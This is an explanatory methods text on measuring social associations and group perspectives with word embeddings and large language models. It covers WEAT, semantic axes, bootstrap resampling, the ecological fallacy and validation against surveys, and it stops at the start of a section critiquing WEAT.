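# Measuring social associations and group perspectives in large language models

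## Associations, perspectives and relational structure

Social associations are the links people make between concepts, such as "nurse" with "woman", poverty with blame, or a political party with "good" or "bad". Social scientists have long measured them with surveys. From the mid-2010s they also measured them in text, by training a statistical model on a community's writing and checking which words ended up close together. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are far more capable but harder to use for this purpose, because they learn from nearly everyone's writing at once. A group's perspective, meaning the associations and opinions that its own members hold, is at best one part of what such a model learns. A researcher has to extract that part and then show that it really is the group's.

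### Meaning as a position among other words

Words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, an idea linguists since the 1950s have called the distributional hypothesis. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates it with the word "ongchoi". Someone who has never seen the word reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic, that it goes well over rice, and that its leaves come with salty sauces. Having read much the same about spinach, chard and collard greens, they correctly guess that ongchoi is a leafy green.

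In the same decade, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues described words by rating how pleasant, intense and controlling they are. On scales like these, "heartbreak" scores 2.5 for pleasantness, 5.7 for intensity and 3.6 for control. A word's meaning, or part of it, can therefore be represented as a point in space, with the three scores as coordinates. Modern methods combine the two ideas by calculating a word's coordinates from the words that appear near it in text.

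A list of numbers used this way is a vector. The simplest kind just counts. In Wikipedia text, Jurafsky and Martin count how often "pie", "data" and "computer" appear near a few other words:

| Neighbour | near "information" | near "digital" | near "cherry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "computer" | 3,325 | 1,670 | 2 |
| "data" | 3,982 | 1,683 | 8 |
| "pie" | 5 | 5 | 442 |

Each column of counts is one word's vector. To compare two columns, multiply the matching entries, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both vectors:

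$$\cos(v,w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}$$

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction, on a scale from -1 to 1. It divides by the vectors' lengths so that frequent words don't look similar to everything. For example, "information" scores .996 with "digital" and .018 with "cherry".

Static word embeddings such as word2vec replace the counts with one fixed vector per word, typically made up of 50 to 1,000 learned numbers. Word2vec learns these numbers by predicting whether one word is likely to appear near another, and researchers then keep the numbers and discard the predictions. Directions in the resulting space can carry social meaning. In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) drew a line from masculine to feminine words and found "nurse" and "nanny" toward the feminine end and "engineer" and "lawyer" toward the masculine end. A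 word's position on this line measures its association with gender. The more contexts "nurse" shares with "she" or "woman", the closer it is to the feminine end.

### What changes with a language model

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To do this well across a vast body of writing, it has to learn a great deal, including that roses are flowers. It can also learn associations that nobody put in deliberately. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out that a model trained on enough sentences like "The professor said that he" may come to link professors with male pronouns.

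Between the input and the prediction, the model computes a vector for each token at each of its layers. These vectors are its hidden states, or activations. A static embedding has a single vector for "mouse", whether the word means the animal or the computer device. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, this is true only of the input layer (layer 0), and the vector at any later layer also takes in all the preceding words. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) used this contrast when it matched brain recordings to the model's vectors. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that in three early models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, a static vector could account for less than 5% of the variance, on average, in a word's vectors across contexts.

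A language model's vector for "nurse" varies with context and layer, so a researcher has to choose a sentence, a position in it and a layer, and the result may depend on that choice. Researchers can also use this dependence on context, because a prompt changes the model's activations without changing its weights. For example, an instruction to respond as a conservative Republican can alter the vector for every word after it.

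### Whose associations?

If a researcher asks a language model how blind people feel about immigration, the answer could reflect the model's default associations, which it produces when no speaker is specified. It could also reflect what blind people themselves think, or what sighted people suppose blind people think. A fluent answer gives little indication of which of these the researcher has measured.

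In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) collected free-text answers from members of 16 demographic groups and from people outside those groups imitating them, with 3,200 participants in all. They then prompted four models to answer as each group and measured which set of human answers the models' answers were closer to. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", which is a sighted person's idea of what a blind person would bring up.

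For questions about what it is like to belong to a group, Wang and colleagues made 24 comparisons per identity, using six measures on each of four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. Their explanation for the pattern, including the surprising last figure, is that writers rarely attach their identity to what they write, so a phrase like "a White person" appears mostly in text *about* White people, and that White Americans seldom remark on their own race. The effect did not appear on tasks such as judging whether a message is offensive. The models date from 2023, so the counts are out of date, but the explanation could still apply because newer models also learn from text written by people.

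A model's default perspective is no safer as a stand-in for a group. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested whether words that Llama 3.1 8B internally associates more with "liberal" are also associated more with "good". The two associations were strongly related when the model was given a liberal or conservative persona, but in opposite directions. With no instruction they were almost unrelated, so the default matched neither group.

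Each of the targets is legitimate, but it is a mistake to measure one and report the result as another. Someone studying stereotypes of blind people, for example, wants the sighted view and should measure that.

### Relations among concepts, opinions and groups

Researchers are rarely interested in only a single association. They also want to know the relational structure, meaning how multiple concepts or opinions are related, beyond the value of each one. The phrase "relational structure" covers three quite different things.

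*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated words on scales such as free–unfree and equal–unequal. The analysis covers 360 words and 32 scales. Researchers can use the average ratings to check whether words people see as freer are also seen as more equal, and whether a model's vectors show the same pattern.

Public opinion researchers use the term "constraint" for how well one of a person's opinions predicts another, such as how well support for stricter gun laws predicts that person's view on taxes. Measuring it requires many people who have each answered questions on both topics.

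Associations can also be measured between group averages, for example by testing whether the states, age groups or parties with high support for gun laws also tend to have high support for higher taxes. In this case each data point is a group rather than an individual.

Success on one of these does not establish success on the others. Suppose that, of 100 people, 50 support stricter gun laws and 50 support higher taxes. The correlation between the two opinions is 1 if the same 50 people support both, and -1 if nobody supports both. A simulated population can therefore match both percentages (the marginal distributions) exactly without reproducing the constraint between the opinions.

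Adding more groups does not rescue the inference. In 1950 Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, showed this with the 1930 United States census. Among individuals, being foreign-born went with being illiterate, weakly (a correlation of .118). Across the states, the percentage of foreign-born residents and the percentage of illiterate residents correlated at -.526. The sign flipped. (The usual explanation is that immigrants settled in states where the native-born population was unusually literate.) Robinson's equation for the link, rearranged, is

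$$r = \eta_X\eta_Y\, r_e + \sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}\; r_w$$

where *r* is the correlation over all persons, *r<sub>e</sub>* the correlation among group averages, and *r<sub>w</sub>* the average correlation inside the groups. Each η measures how far the groups differ on that variable, from 0 for no difference to 1 when group membership settles everything. Suppose group membership explains 4% of the variance in each of two opinions, so that both ηs are 0.2. Then *r* = 0.04 *r<sub>e</sub>* + 0.96 *r<sub>w</sub>*. A model could get every group average right and still leave the relation among persons almost wholly undetermined.

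*Where You Are Is Who You Are?*, a review of geographical psychology, cautions that traits that distinguish individuals well, such as the "big five" personality traits, may distinguish regions poorly.

In the 360-word survey, each respondent rated only some of the word–scale pairs, and about 24 people rated each pair. The averages describe the meanings people share, but two people can agree on what "tax" and "freedom" connote and still combine their opinions on policy in entirely different ways. Even if a model's vectors match these averages, a separate test is needed of whether its simulated citizens combine opinions as real people do.

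### When the corpus was the perspective

With static embeddings, it seemed clear whose associations were being measured. The geometry of a model trained on the texts of one period or community reflected the associations of that period or community. As the sociologists Nelson and Einhorn wrote in *Quantifying Culture from Embeddings to Generation* (2026), "The corpus was the perspective." When computer scientists found that word2vec completed "man is to surgeon as woman is to" with "nurse", they saw a defect to remove, whereas sociologists saw a measurement of the associations in the training texts.

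Nelson and Einhorn's leading example is a study by Nelson of nineteenth-century narratives from the American South. The vectors for Black women and White women were both closer to domestic life than those for men, but Black women's were closer to the economy and White women's to high culture. Nelson and Einhorn read such differences as approximating how each group experienced the world. However, the vectors reflect where the narratives place Black women, which is Black women's own perspective only to the extent that Black women wrote the narratives. Choosing a corpus determines whose combined perspective is measured, but does not separate its authors' perspectives from one another.

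With earlier models, researchers could at least identify who wrote the training texts. A large language model mixes languages, centuries and communities in one set of weights. Nelson and Einhorn find it paradoxical that these newer models handle context far better, which brings them closer to the way people learn meanings, yet correspond to no one's position in society. They ask, "can a model that has encoded everyone's culture still represent anyone's?" They cite several studies in which models answering surveys as particular people gave answers clustered in a narrow range. As possible remedies, they discuss activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's hidden states while it runs, and bounded models, which are trained only on texts from a known period or community. They regard both as provisional.

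Their deeper worry is that these simulations are hard to validate. If a model simulating someone in 1914 mentions a building that went up in 1928, a historian can catch the error. It is much harder to notice when the model gets the facts right but arranges them by present-day moral assumptions, and researchers can't go back and ask people from 1914. Validation is easier for living groups because researchers can put the same questions to their members. Newer evidence is also somewhat more encouraging than the chapter. Kozlowski and colleagues found that political personas shift a model's geometry in ways that partly match embeddings trained on partisan texts.

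### Does scale flatten perspectives?

Nelson and Einhorn offer the Platonic Representation Hypothesis as one possible reason why large models might lose the differences among groups. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared models by checking whether items that are near neighbours in one model's space are also near neighbours in another's. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones resembled each other more, and language models that predicted text better also aligned more closely with vision models. They suggest three pressures towards convergence. Each added task rules out some representations, larger models are likelier to find the best of those that remain, and deep networks favour simple solutions,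 more strongly as they grow.

If that is right, Nelson and Einhorn reason, homogeneity may be a lasting consequence of scale. This is a hypothesis, and it offers only weak support for conclusions about group perspectives, because Huh and colleagues studied whether *different models* come to resemble each other, not whether *one model* keeps the perspectives of different groups apart. Two models could converge completely and both contain an accurate account of how liberals and conservatives differ, since that difference is a fact about the world that text records. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately. They also accept that models with access to different information cannot fully converge, so a model trained only on one community's texts could remain different from others. The convergence they found between language and vision was modest,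 with a score of 0.16 out of a maximum of 1.

Even that evidence is disputed. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity scores rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. Wider models score higher by chance, and deeper models have more pairs of layers to search for the best match. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the items to remove any true correspondence, recomputed the scores, and counted only similarity above the shuffled results. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The models still tended to place the same items near each other, but the distances between items did not match. This remaining similarity is a much weaker threat to social measurement, because two networks could give a word the same close neighbours and still place it differently on a line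 from masculine to feminine.

Two papers raise more far-reaching philosophical objections. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but finds no good reason to say they are converging on an underlying reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the reported alignment may be spurious correlation.

Wang and colleagues offer a rival explanation for narrow answers that doesn't require convergence among models. They argue that the training objective, by rewarding likely text, discourages a wide range of acceptable answers. Although narrow simulated answers have been observed, the Platonic account of them is a conjecture. Its main evidence comes from images and captions and includes no test of group opinions.

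### Target, instrument and benchmark

Anyone planning a measurement therefore has three choices to make, and should choose the target first because it limits the other two. Embeddings trained on a group's own texts suit questions about its writers' associations, if there is enough text. Prompting takes few resources and works on any model, but it is the method most likely to pick up outsiders' views. Reading hidden states, fine-tuning (further training) on a group's texts or survey answers, and activation steering all require access to the model's internals or weights, and each can fail in a different way.

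The human benchmark has to match the claim:

| Claim | Human data that can test it |
|---|---|
| The model's default association is typical of the public | Ratings from a general-population sample |
| The model reproduces what a group's members think | Answers from members of the group |
| The model reproduces what others think of the group | Outsiders' descriptions or imitations of the group |
| Concepts relate as they do for people | Many words, each rated on many scales |
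| Opinions relate as they do within persons | Individual records with several answers from each person |
| Group averages relate as they do in society | Averages for many groups on the same questions |

Published poll results usually give only the percentage choosing each answer, overall and by group. These percentages are enough for the last row of the table, but testing the row on opinions within persons requires each respondent's answers.

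## Computing associations from static word embeddings

Measuring a group's associations with a static word embedding takes five steps:

1. Choose a corpus that can stand for the group.
2. Train an embedding on it.
3. Choose lists of words for the concepts of interest.
4. Compute how close the lists lie to one another.
5. Repeat the training, with new random seeds and resampled texts, to find out how far the result moves.

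### Choosing the corpus

The published version of *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski et al., 2019) uses embeddings trained on Google Ngrams, a collection of single words and short word sequences from about 6% of all books ever published. The paper uses only the five-word sequences, which the collection includes only if they occur more than 40 times. This filter works well for studying associations that nearly everybody shares, but it removes much of what is peculiar to a subculture. Poor and marginalised people also seldom got into print, so the paper limits its conclusions to a "literary public".

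The other constraint is corpus size. An embedding must be trained on at least several million words to solve analogies reliably, so groups that left few texts are hard to study this way. Kozlowski and colleagues had between 21 and 120 billion words for each decade of the twentieth century.

A corpus can represent the people who wrote it or what its readers might learn from it. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster (2020), in *Machine learning as a model for cultural learning*, trained word2vec on *New York Times* articles and found obesity linked to gender, immorality, poor health and low social class. They treat the embedding as a model of what someone could learn from the newspaper. This does not establish whether the journalists or subscribers hold those associations.

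### How word2vec learns its vectors

Word2vec comes in two versions. Continuous bag-of-words (CBOW) predicts a word from its neighbours, and skip-gram predicts the neighbours from the word. The usual form of skip-gram works like this:

1. Every word in the vocabulary gets two vectors of random numbers. The program uses one of them, *w*, when the word is at the centre of a passage, and the other, *c*, when the word is a neighbour.
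2. A window slides along the text. With "nurse" at the centre of "the nurse said she was tired", and a window of two words on each side, the real neighbours are "the", "said" and "she".
3. For each real neighbour, the program draws a few random words from the vocabulary, such as "gravel", to serve as false neighbours.
4. It estimates the probability that a pair is real by taking the dot product of the two vectors and passing it through the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>-x</sup>), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
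5. It corrects the vectors in proportion to the error:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\Big[\big(1-\sigma(w\cdot c)\big)\,c \;-\; \sum_i \sigma(w\cdot n_i)\,n_i\Big]$$

Here *c* is the real neighbour's vector, the *n<sub>i</sub>* are the false neighbours' vectors, and η is a small step size. If the program gave "nurse" and "she" a probability of .5, it moves the vector for "nurse" towards the vector for "she" at half strength, and at .95 it does so at one-twentieth strength. It also makes a corresponding correction to the neighbour vectors. After training, researchers normally keep the *w* vectors and discard the neighbour vectors.

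If two words appear near the same other words, training moves their vectors in the same directions, so the vectors end up close together even if the two words never occur in the same sentence. Kozlowski and colleagues give the example of "doctor" and "lawyer", which both appear near "work" and "office".

The researcher has to set the length of the vectors, the width of the window and a minimum word frequency. Kozlowski and colleagues used vectors of 300 numbers and dropped words that appeared fewer than 25 times in a decade. GloVe, the other common method, fits its vectors to counts of how often words occur together across the whole corpus. All the measurements below work with either method.

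### Choosing the words

No single word covers a concept such as wealth, so researchers use lists of words. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan took their lists for *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017) from published psychology experiments, which left them little room to pick words that would give the result they expected. They dropped African American names that were too rare in the corpus, then deleted the same number of European American names at random to keep the lists equal in length.

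Kozlowski and colleagues collected antonyms from five thesauri, including two from the early 1900s because vocabulary changes. In their corpus, "penurious" appears only in the early decades and "underprivileged" only in the late ones.

List words can also have unwanted meanings. "Black" and "white" are colours as well as races, and converting a corpus to lower case removes the capital letter that sometimes marks the racial meaning. Kozlowski and colleagues recovered racial associations poorly from Google Ngrams, suspected that this ambiguity was partly responsible, and left race out of their historical analysis. Printing the nearest neighbours of every list word is quick and can catch such problems early.

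### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan and colleagues modelled the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair concepts. People respond faster when they already associate the two concepts. WEAT replaces response time with cosine similarity between word embeddings.

It takes four lists. Two contain target words, say career words (*X*) and family words (*Y*). The other two contain attribute words, say male terms (*A*) and female terms (*B*). Each target word *w* gets a score, its average similarity to the male terms minus its average similarity to the female terms:

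$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size *d* is the difference between the two target lists' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words together:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{sd}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

Suppose two career words score .15 and .10, and two family words score -.20 and -.25. The averages are .125 and -.225, a difference of .35. The sample standard deviation of the four scores is .204, so *d* is about 1.7.

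If every score were halved, the difference would fall to .175, but the standard deviation would also halve, so *d* would still be 1.7. An embedding in which careers are weakly associated with men can therefore give the same *d* as one in which the association is strong. Because *d* measures how cleanly the two lists separate, the raw difference should also be reported to show how large the association is.

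*d* also has an upper limit of 2 when the two lists are the same size, because the standard deviation covers both lists and so grows with the gap between them. With the sample standard deviation and only four words, the limit is 1.73, which the example almost reaches. The usual convention in psychology, that 0.8 is a large effect, is a poor guide here. For male and female names against career and family words, Caliskan and colleagues found a *d* of 1.81, close to the maximum, while the human experiment had found 0.72. They caution that the two figures aren't directly comparable.

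To test significance, WEAT asks how often a random division of the target words would do as well. The researcher pools *X* and *Y*, splits the pool into two new lists of equal size, and recalculates the sum of scores in one list minus the sum in the other. The *p*-value is the share of splits that give a larger result than the real one. (One sentence in the paper describes shuffling the attribute words, but the formula shuffles the targets.)

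Four words can be split between two lists of two in only six ways. The real split gives the highest value, .70, and the next highest is .10. Counting the real split as one of the six, as it should be, *p* is 1/6, or .17. This is the lowest *p* possible with lists this short, so no association between them could be significant. Two lists of eight allow 12,870 splits. Two lists of 25 allow over 100 trillion, so researchers take a random sample of them; *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) used 100,000.

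Caliskan and colleagues stress that the "subjects" in this test are words. A small *p*-value means that the result probably doesn't depend on which career words happened to be on the list. It isn't evidence that many writers share the association, or that another sample of their texts would show it.

Caliskan and colleagues ran WEAT on a GloVe embedding of 840 billion tokens of web text and reproduced every human finding they tried. For example, flowers were more strongly associated with pleasantness than insects were (*d* = 1.50), as were European American names compared with African American names (1.41). Some of these associations are prejudices and others reflect facts. In a variant of the test that scores single words against an outside statistic, how strongly 50 occupation words were associated with women correlated at .90 with the percentage of women in those jobs in the United States.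 These results don't isolate any one group's associations, because the corpus was the English-language web at large. Caliskan and colleagues suggested that the same test could compare demographic groups, given large corpora written by members of each group.

### Semantic axes

Subtracting one word's vector from another's gives a direction. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues looked for pairs of words whose difference is nearly parallel to "she" minus "he". They found pairs such as sewing–carpentry, softball–baseball and cupcakes–pizzas, some of which Nelson (2020) reproduces in a talk. To reduce gender bias in the embedding, they took words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", and subtracted the part of each vector that lies along the gender direction. They kept that part for words like "queen", whose meaning includes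 gender.

Kozlowski and colleagues kept the direction and used it as a ruler. A single pair is unreliable, because "rich" and "poor" differ in other ways than wealth ("rich" also describes food, for example). They therefore averaged the differences over many pairs *P*, up to 42 for affluence:

$$a = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(p,q)\in P}(p-q)$$

A word's position on the axis is the cosine similarity between its vector and *a*. In an embedding of Google News text, "golf" and "tennis" fall on the affluent side, "boxing" and "camping" on the poor side, and "baseball" near zero. About ten word pairs worked nearly as well as 40, and shuffling the pairings of rich and poor words changed little. With the formula above, shuffling changes nothing, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.

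This also shows how closely axes and WEAT are related. If every word vector has length 1, and the lists *A* and *B* are the two ends of the axis, then

$$s(w,A,B) = w\cdot a = |a|\cos(w,a)$$

The WEAT score of a single word is its position on the axis multiplied by the axis's length, so the two methods always rank words in the same order. WEAT then compares two lists of target words, whereas researchers can place any word in the vocabulary on an axis and cross that axis with others. In the preprint of their study, Kozlowski and colleagues crossed a class axis with a political one. "Prius" and "latte" scored as liberal and affluent, "union" and "hippie" as liberal but not affluent, and "golf" and "steak" as conservative and affluent.

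### Cosines between axes

Axes are also vectors, so the cosine between two of them can be computed. This is the simplest measure an embedding offers of the relational structure among concepts. A cosine near 0 means that the two distinctions are unrelated in the corpus, while a high cosine means that words on one side of the first distinction tend to be on the corresponding side of the second.

Kozlowski and colleagues used static word embeddings to study how Americans understood social class. They trained a separate embedding on books from each decade from the 1900s to the 1990s and built seven axes in each: affluence, employment (owner versus worker), status, education, cultivation, morality and gender. In the 1900s, affluence was closest to cultivation and status, and only weakly related to education. By the 1990s, education was closer to affluence than any other axis was.

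To test whether education was associated with affluence only through cultivation, they regressed the affluence scores of the 50,000 most common words on their education and cultivation scores. In the first half of the century, if two words were equally associated with cultivation, the one more associated with education was slightly less associated with affluence. By the end of the century, it was clearly more associated with affluence.

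Most of the other angles between axes barely changed over the century. Cultivation, morality and education stayed close together, and ownership stayed slightly on the immoral side. Individual words kept shifting along the axes, however. Their positions on an axis usually correlated above .9 between adjacent decades, but only .6 to .7 between the 1900s and the 1990s. At the owners' end of the employment axis, "speculator" and "mogul" replaced "lords" and "earl". Detecting both the stability and the change required measuring the axes as well as individual words.

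The angles also show why a flat map can't represent cultivation, employment and status accurately. Kozlowski and colleagues measured 90° between cultivation and employment, 85.5° between cultivation and status, and 79.3° between employment and status. On a flat map with the first two angles, status would have to lie either 4.5° from employment or almost directly opposite it, rather than at the measured 79.3°.

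Small cosines can easily arise by chance, though. An angle of 85.5° corresponds to a cosine of .08, and two random directions in 300 dimensions quite often differ from a right angle by that much. An angle of 79.3° corresponds to a cosine of .19, which is much less likely to arise by chance. The preprint has a useful safeguard against reading meaning into chance alignments. It compares the axis of interest with axes from 1,775 antonym pairs in the lexical database WordNet and discusses only the closest.

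### Repeating the measurement

Word2vec starts with random numbers and draws false neighbours at random, so two runs on the same corpus give different vectors. A researcher should train several times with different seeds and report the spread of the final score. This spread measures only the noise from the algorithm, not how much the result depends on which texts are in the corpus.

Kozlowski and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for estimating a confidence interval around an association score. The researcher draws documents from the corpus at random, with replacement, to build 20 new corpora of the original size, then trains an embedding on each and computes the score. The second-lowest and second-highest scores bound a 90% confidence interval; 40 corpora give a 95% interval. When the corpus is too big for this, they split it into 20 separate parts and rescale the variation in scores among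 them. Words that are rare, or that mean different things in different texts, have wide intervals.

Each resampled corpus needs its own training run, so bootstrap intervals also include some random variation from training. Training with a few different seeds on the unchanged corpus shows how much of the interval width comes from this variation.

### Comparing separate corpora

The most direct way to obtain group perspectives is to train one embedding per group and compare cosines, WEAT scores or positions on axes across the embeddings. The vectors themselves aren't comparable, because every training run produces its own arbitrary coordinates.

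Most studies of this kind compare time periods. *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) tracks stereotypes in the United States decade by decade. According to a news account that Bownds (2018) quotes on his blog, words for competence, such as "resourceful" and "clever", slowly became less associated with men, while words for appearance, such as "alluring" and "homely", stayed just as associated with women. Asian names moved away from terms for outsiders, and words about terrorism moved closer to words about Islam.

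The same design works for groups that lived at the same time. Kozlowski and colleagues also trained embeddings on every twentieth-century sociology article in the JSTOR archive and compared the discipline's idea of class with that of books in general. As sociologists came to believe that education brings income by conferring cultivation, education in the wider literature was becoming less dependent on cultivation. In the preprint, they compared American and British books from 1890 to 1910, a period they chose because exchange between the two countries had not yet blurred the differences. Studies that train embeddings on partisan texts use the same design.

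A comparison between groups is only as reliable as the match between their corpora. If one group's texts are novels and the other's are technical reports, differences in genre will look like differences in culture. The statistic *d* can't show which group holds an association more strongly, because it ignores the overall size of the scores. The raw difference is better for that, but the general level of cosines varies with the amount of text and the training settings, so both embeddings should be trained with the same settings on similar amounts of text.

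### Adding vectors within one corpus

Often there is too little text by a group to train a separate embedding on. *Leveraging the alignment between machine learning and intersectionality* (Nelson, 2021) instead trained a single embedding on first-person narratives from the nineteenth-century American South and represented each group by adding word vectors. An early version of the study added the vectors for "negro" and "woman" to represent Black women, and those for "caucasian" and "woman" to represent White women.

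Nelson built vectors for social institutions in a similar way, using "housework" plus "children" for the domestic sphere and "money" for the economy. Nelson then took the words nearest each vector to represent how the narratives discuss that institution, and measured each group's association with the institution as the group's average cosine similarity to those words. The neighbours of "culture" included "refinement", "endowments" and "attainments", so a group close to culture in this corpus is one that the narratives portray as refined.

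The gap in culture between Black and White women, described earlier, also held for men. In the narratives, Black men were also closer than White women to words of authority, although White women held real power over enslaved men. Nelson then read passages from the narratives closely to see what explained the distances.

Of slightly more than 400 narratives, Nelson counted 48 by Black women, 41 by White women, 89 by White men, and 243 by Black men or about Black people. Black women therefore wrote roughly one narrative in nine, so the position of "Black women" in the embedding mostly reflects how other people described them. Labels on individual texts can also be misleading, since one passage Nelson quotes was written by a White woman posing as a Black woman.

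Nelson's code, *measuring intersectionality*, resamples by drawing sentences at random to build 40 extra embeddings. This is also a weakness because sentences from the same book are far from independent. Drawing whole narratives would be a stricter test of whether a few long books drive the result.

Addition has a further limit, which follows from the algebra. Let *r* stand for a race vector and *g* for a gender vector. For any word *u*, the gap between White women and Black women, before dividing by lengths, is

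$$(r_{W}+g_{F})\cdot u-(r_{B}+g_{F})\cdot u=(r_{W}-r_{B})\cdot u$$

The gender term cancels, so the gap between White men and Black men is exactly the same. Cosines can depart from this only because the summed vectors differ in length. Nelson's own example, the cosine of each group with "dainty", shows how small the departure can be:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| White | .40 | .25 |
| Black | .26 | .11 |

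The racial gap is .14 among both women and men, and the gender gap is .15 in both races. Yet the theory of intersectionality, which Nelson set out to model, holds that being a Black woman is more than being Black plus being a woman. Nelson's broad findings about race and culture, or gender and the home, don't depend on an interaction between race and gender, so this objection doesn't affect them. A claim that gender works differently for Black and White people does depend on one, and vector addition is poorly suited to detecting it. One alternative is to join phrases such as "black woman" into single tokens before training so that they get their own vectors, but this requires a corpus in which the phrases are common.

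Kantharaju and Schmer-Galunder (2022), in *Extracting Associations of Intersectional Identities with Discourse about Institution from Nigeria*, applied Nelson's method to embeddings of about 31 million Nigerian tweets, with identities defined by gender and wealth. Poor women were most closely associated with the domestic sphere, and poor men with the economy and politics. They call these associations intersectional, but separate gender and wealth gaps added together would produce the same pattern. In each sphere, the poor scored higher than the rich for both genders, and one gender scored higher than the other at both levels of wealth.

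They also conclude that the results show which groups are more vocal about each institution. That doesn't follow, because the vector for "poor women" reflects the content of tweets that mention women and poverty, regardless of who wrote them. About 60% of the tweets came from Lagos, and many poor Nigerians had no access to the technology needed to tweet.

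## Whether embedding associations match what people believe

Static embeddings are older and simpler than language models, but they need the same test of whether their associations match the ones people report. How well they match depends heavily on which association a researcher measures.

### Agreement with surveys

Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, asked 247 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, about 57 identities such as "doctor", "thug", "sister" and "senator". The questions covered seventeen dimensions. About 15 people rated each identity on five scales, from bad to good, powerless to powerful, inactive to active, young to old, and always male to always female. They also estimated what percentage of people with that identity belong to each of five racial or ethnic groups,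 and how readily the identity brings to mind each of seven institutions, such as family, medicine and politics.

Joseph and Morgan then located the same identities in twelve public embeddings, using various word lists and formulas, and correlated the positions with the average ratings. They did the same with three older surveys. The average correlation was .32.

That figure covers both good and poor choices of embedding, list and formula. In a second analysis, they kept only the best combination for each dimension and checked whether it ordered pairs of identities as respondents did, leaving out pairs that respondents had not clearly separated. It ordered 74.9% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They chose the best combinations using the same survey answers, so a researcher without a survey should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

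How well embeddings matched people's beliefs depended more on the social dimension than on the method. The match was best for links to institutions, good for gender and poor for race. Garg and colleagues had earlier found a similar gap, with correlations of .65 for gender and .15 for ethnicity.

Most of the gap comes from how widely the ratings spread. The identities ran from "father" to "mother" on gender, but differed much less on race. Respondents thought every identity disproportionately White, and even "criminal", which they rated the most Black, came to only 47%. Suppose the average ratings have variance *V* across identities, and an embedding reproduces them with random error of variance *E*. The expected correlation is

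$$r=\sqrt{\frac{V}{V+E}}$$

If *E* stays the same, *r* is .95 when *V* is nine times *E* and .32 when *V* is a ninth of *E*. In Joseph and Morgan's data, embeddings recovered a dimension more accurately when the ratings on it varied more, with a correlation of .91 between variance and accuracy. A low correlation for race is therefore weak evidence that embeddings contain little about race. Testing identities that are strongly racialised but not gendered might well reverse the result.

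The result for gender is good partly because some of the identities, such as "mother", "brother" and "daughter", are gendered by definition. But the embeddings also reflect stereotypes. On an older survey about the gender of 287 occupations, the best measures ordered 82.1% of comparisons correctly.

Accuracy was nearly perfect for identities at the extremes of a scale and much less predictable near the middle. For perceived Blackness, the best measure ranked "thug" and "criminal" perfectly but not "liberal", and Joseph and Morgan could not explain why. They also asked 402 other people questions such as which of four identities a mother is most likely to also have. Embeddings were more accurate on the dimensions that mattered more in these judgements.

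All of this concerns beliefs that Americans share. Joseph and Morgan assumed broad agreement and did not record the raters' demographics. Their results support using a general-purpose embedding to measure common stereotypes, but do not show whether an embedding of one group's texts matches what that group's members think.

### Rare names look unpleasant

An embedding score can also correlate with people's attitudes for the wrong reason. This happened in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022), which measured anti-Black bias in 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. For each area, the researchers used WEAT to compare how strongly typically Black and typically White names were associated with pleasant and unpleasant words. The scores correlated with all five outside measures, which included Implicit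 Association Test results, survey answers and residential segregation, even after controlling for poverty, education, population and region. But three of the five correlations had an unexpected sign. For example, areas where White residents expressed more racial resentment had lower bias scores.

The cause was word frequency. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to group words of similar frequency together. A rare name therefore ends up closer to unpleasant words, regardless of what people write about people with that name. Black names are rare on Twitter in places where few Black people live, so the score is higher there.

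When van Loon and colleagues controlled for the share of name mentions that were Black names, none of the five correlations remained significant. They call the measured bias "a complete methodological artifact". This is persuasive for implicit bias, where the correlation fell from .23 to .06, but slightly too strong as a general claim. The coefficient for segregation was -.12 both with the standard controls and with the control for name frequency, although it was significant only with the standard controls.

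Van Loon and colleagues recommend controlling for relative frequency when comparing corpora, or using embedding methods designed to keep frequency out of the vectors. Within a single corpus, a researcher can choose names of similar frequency.

### What is wrong with WEAT

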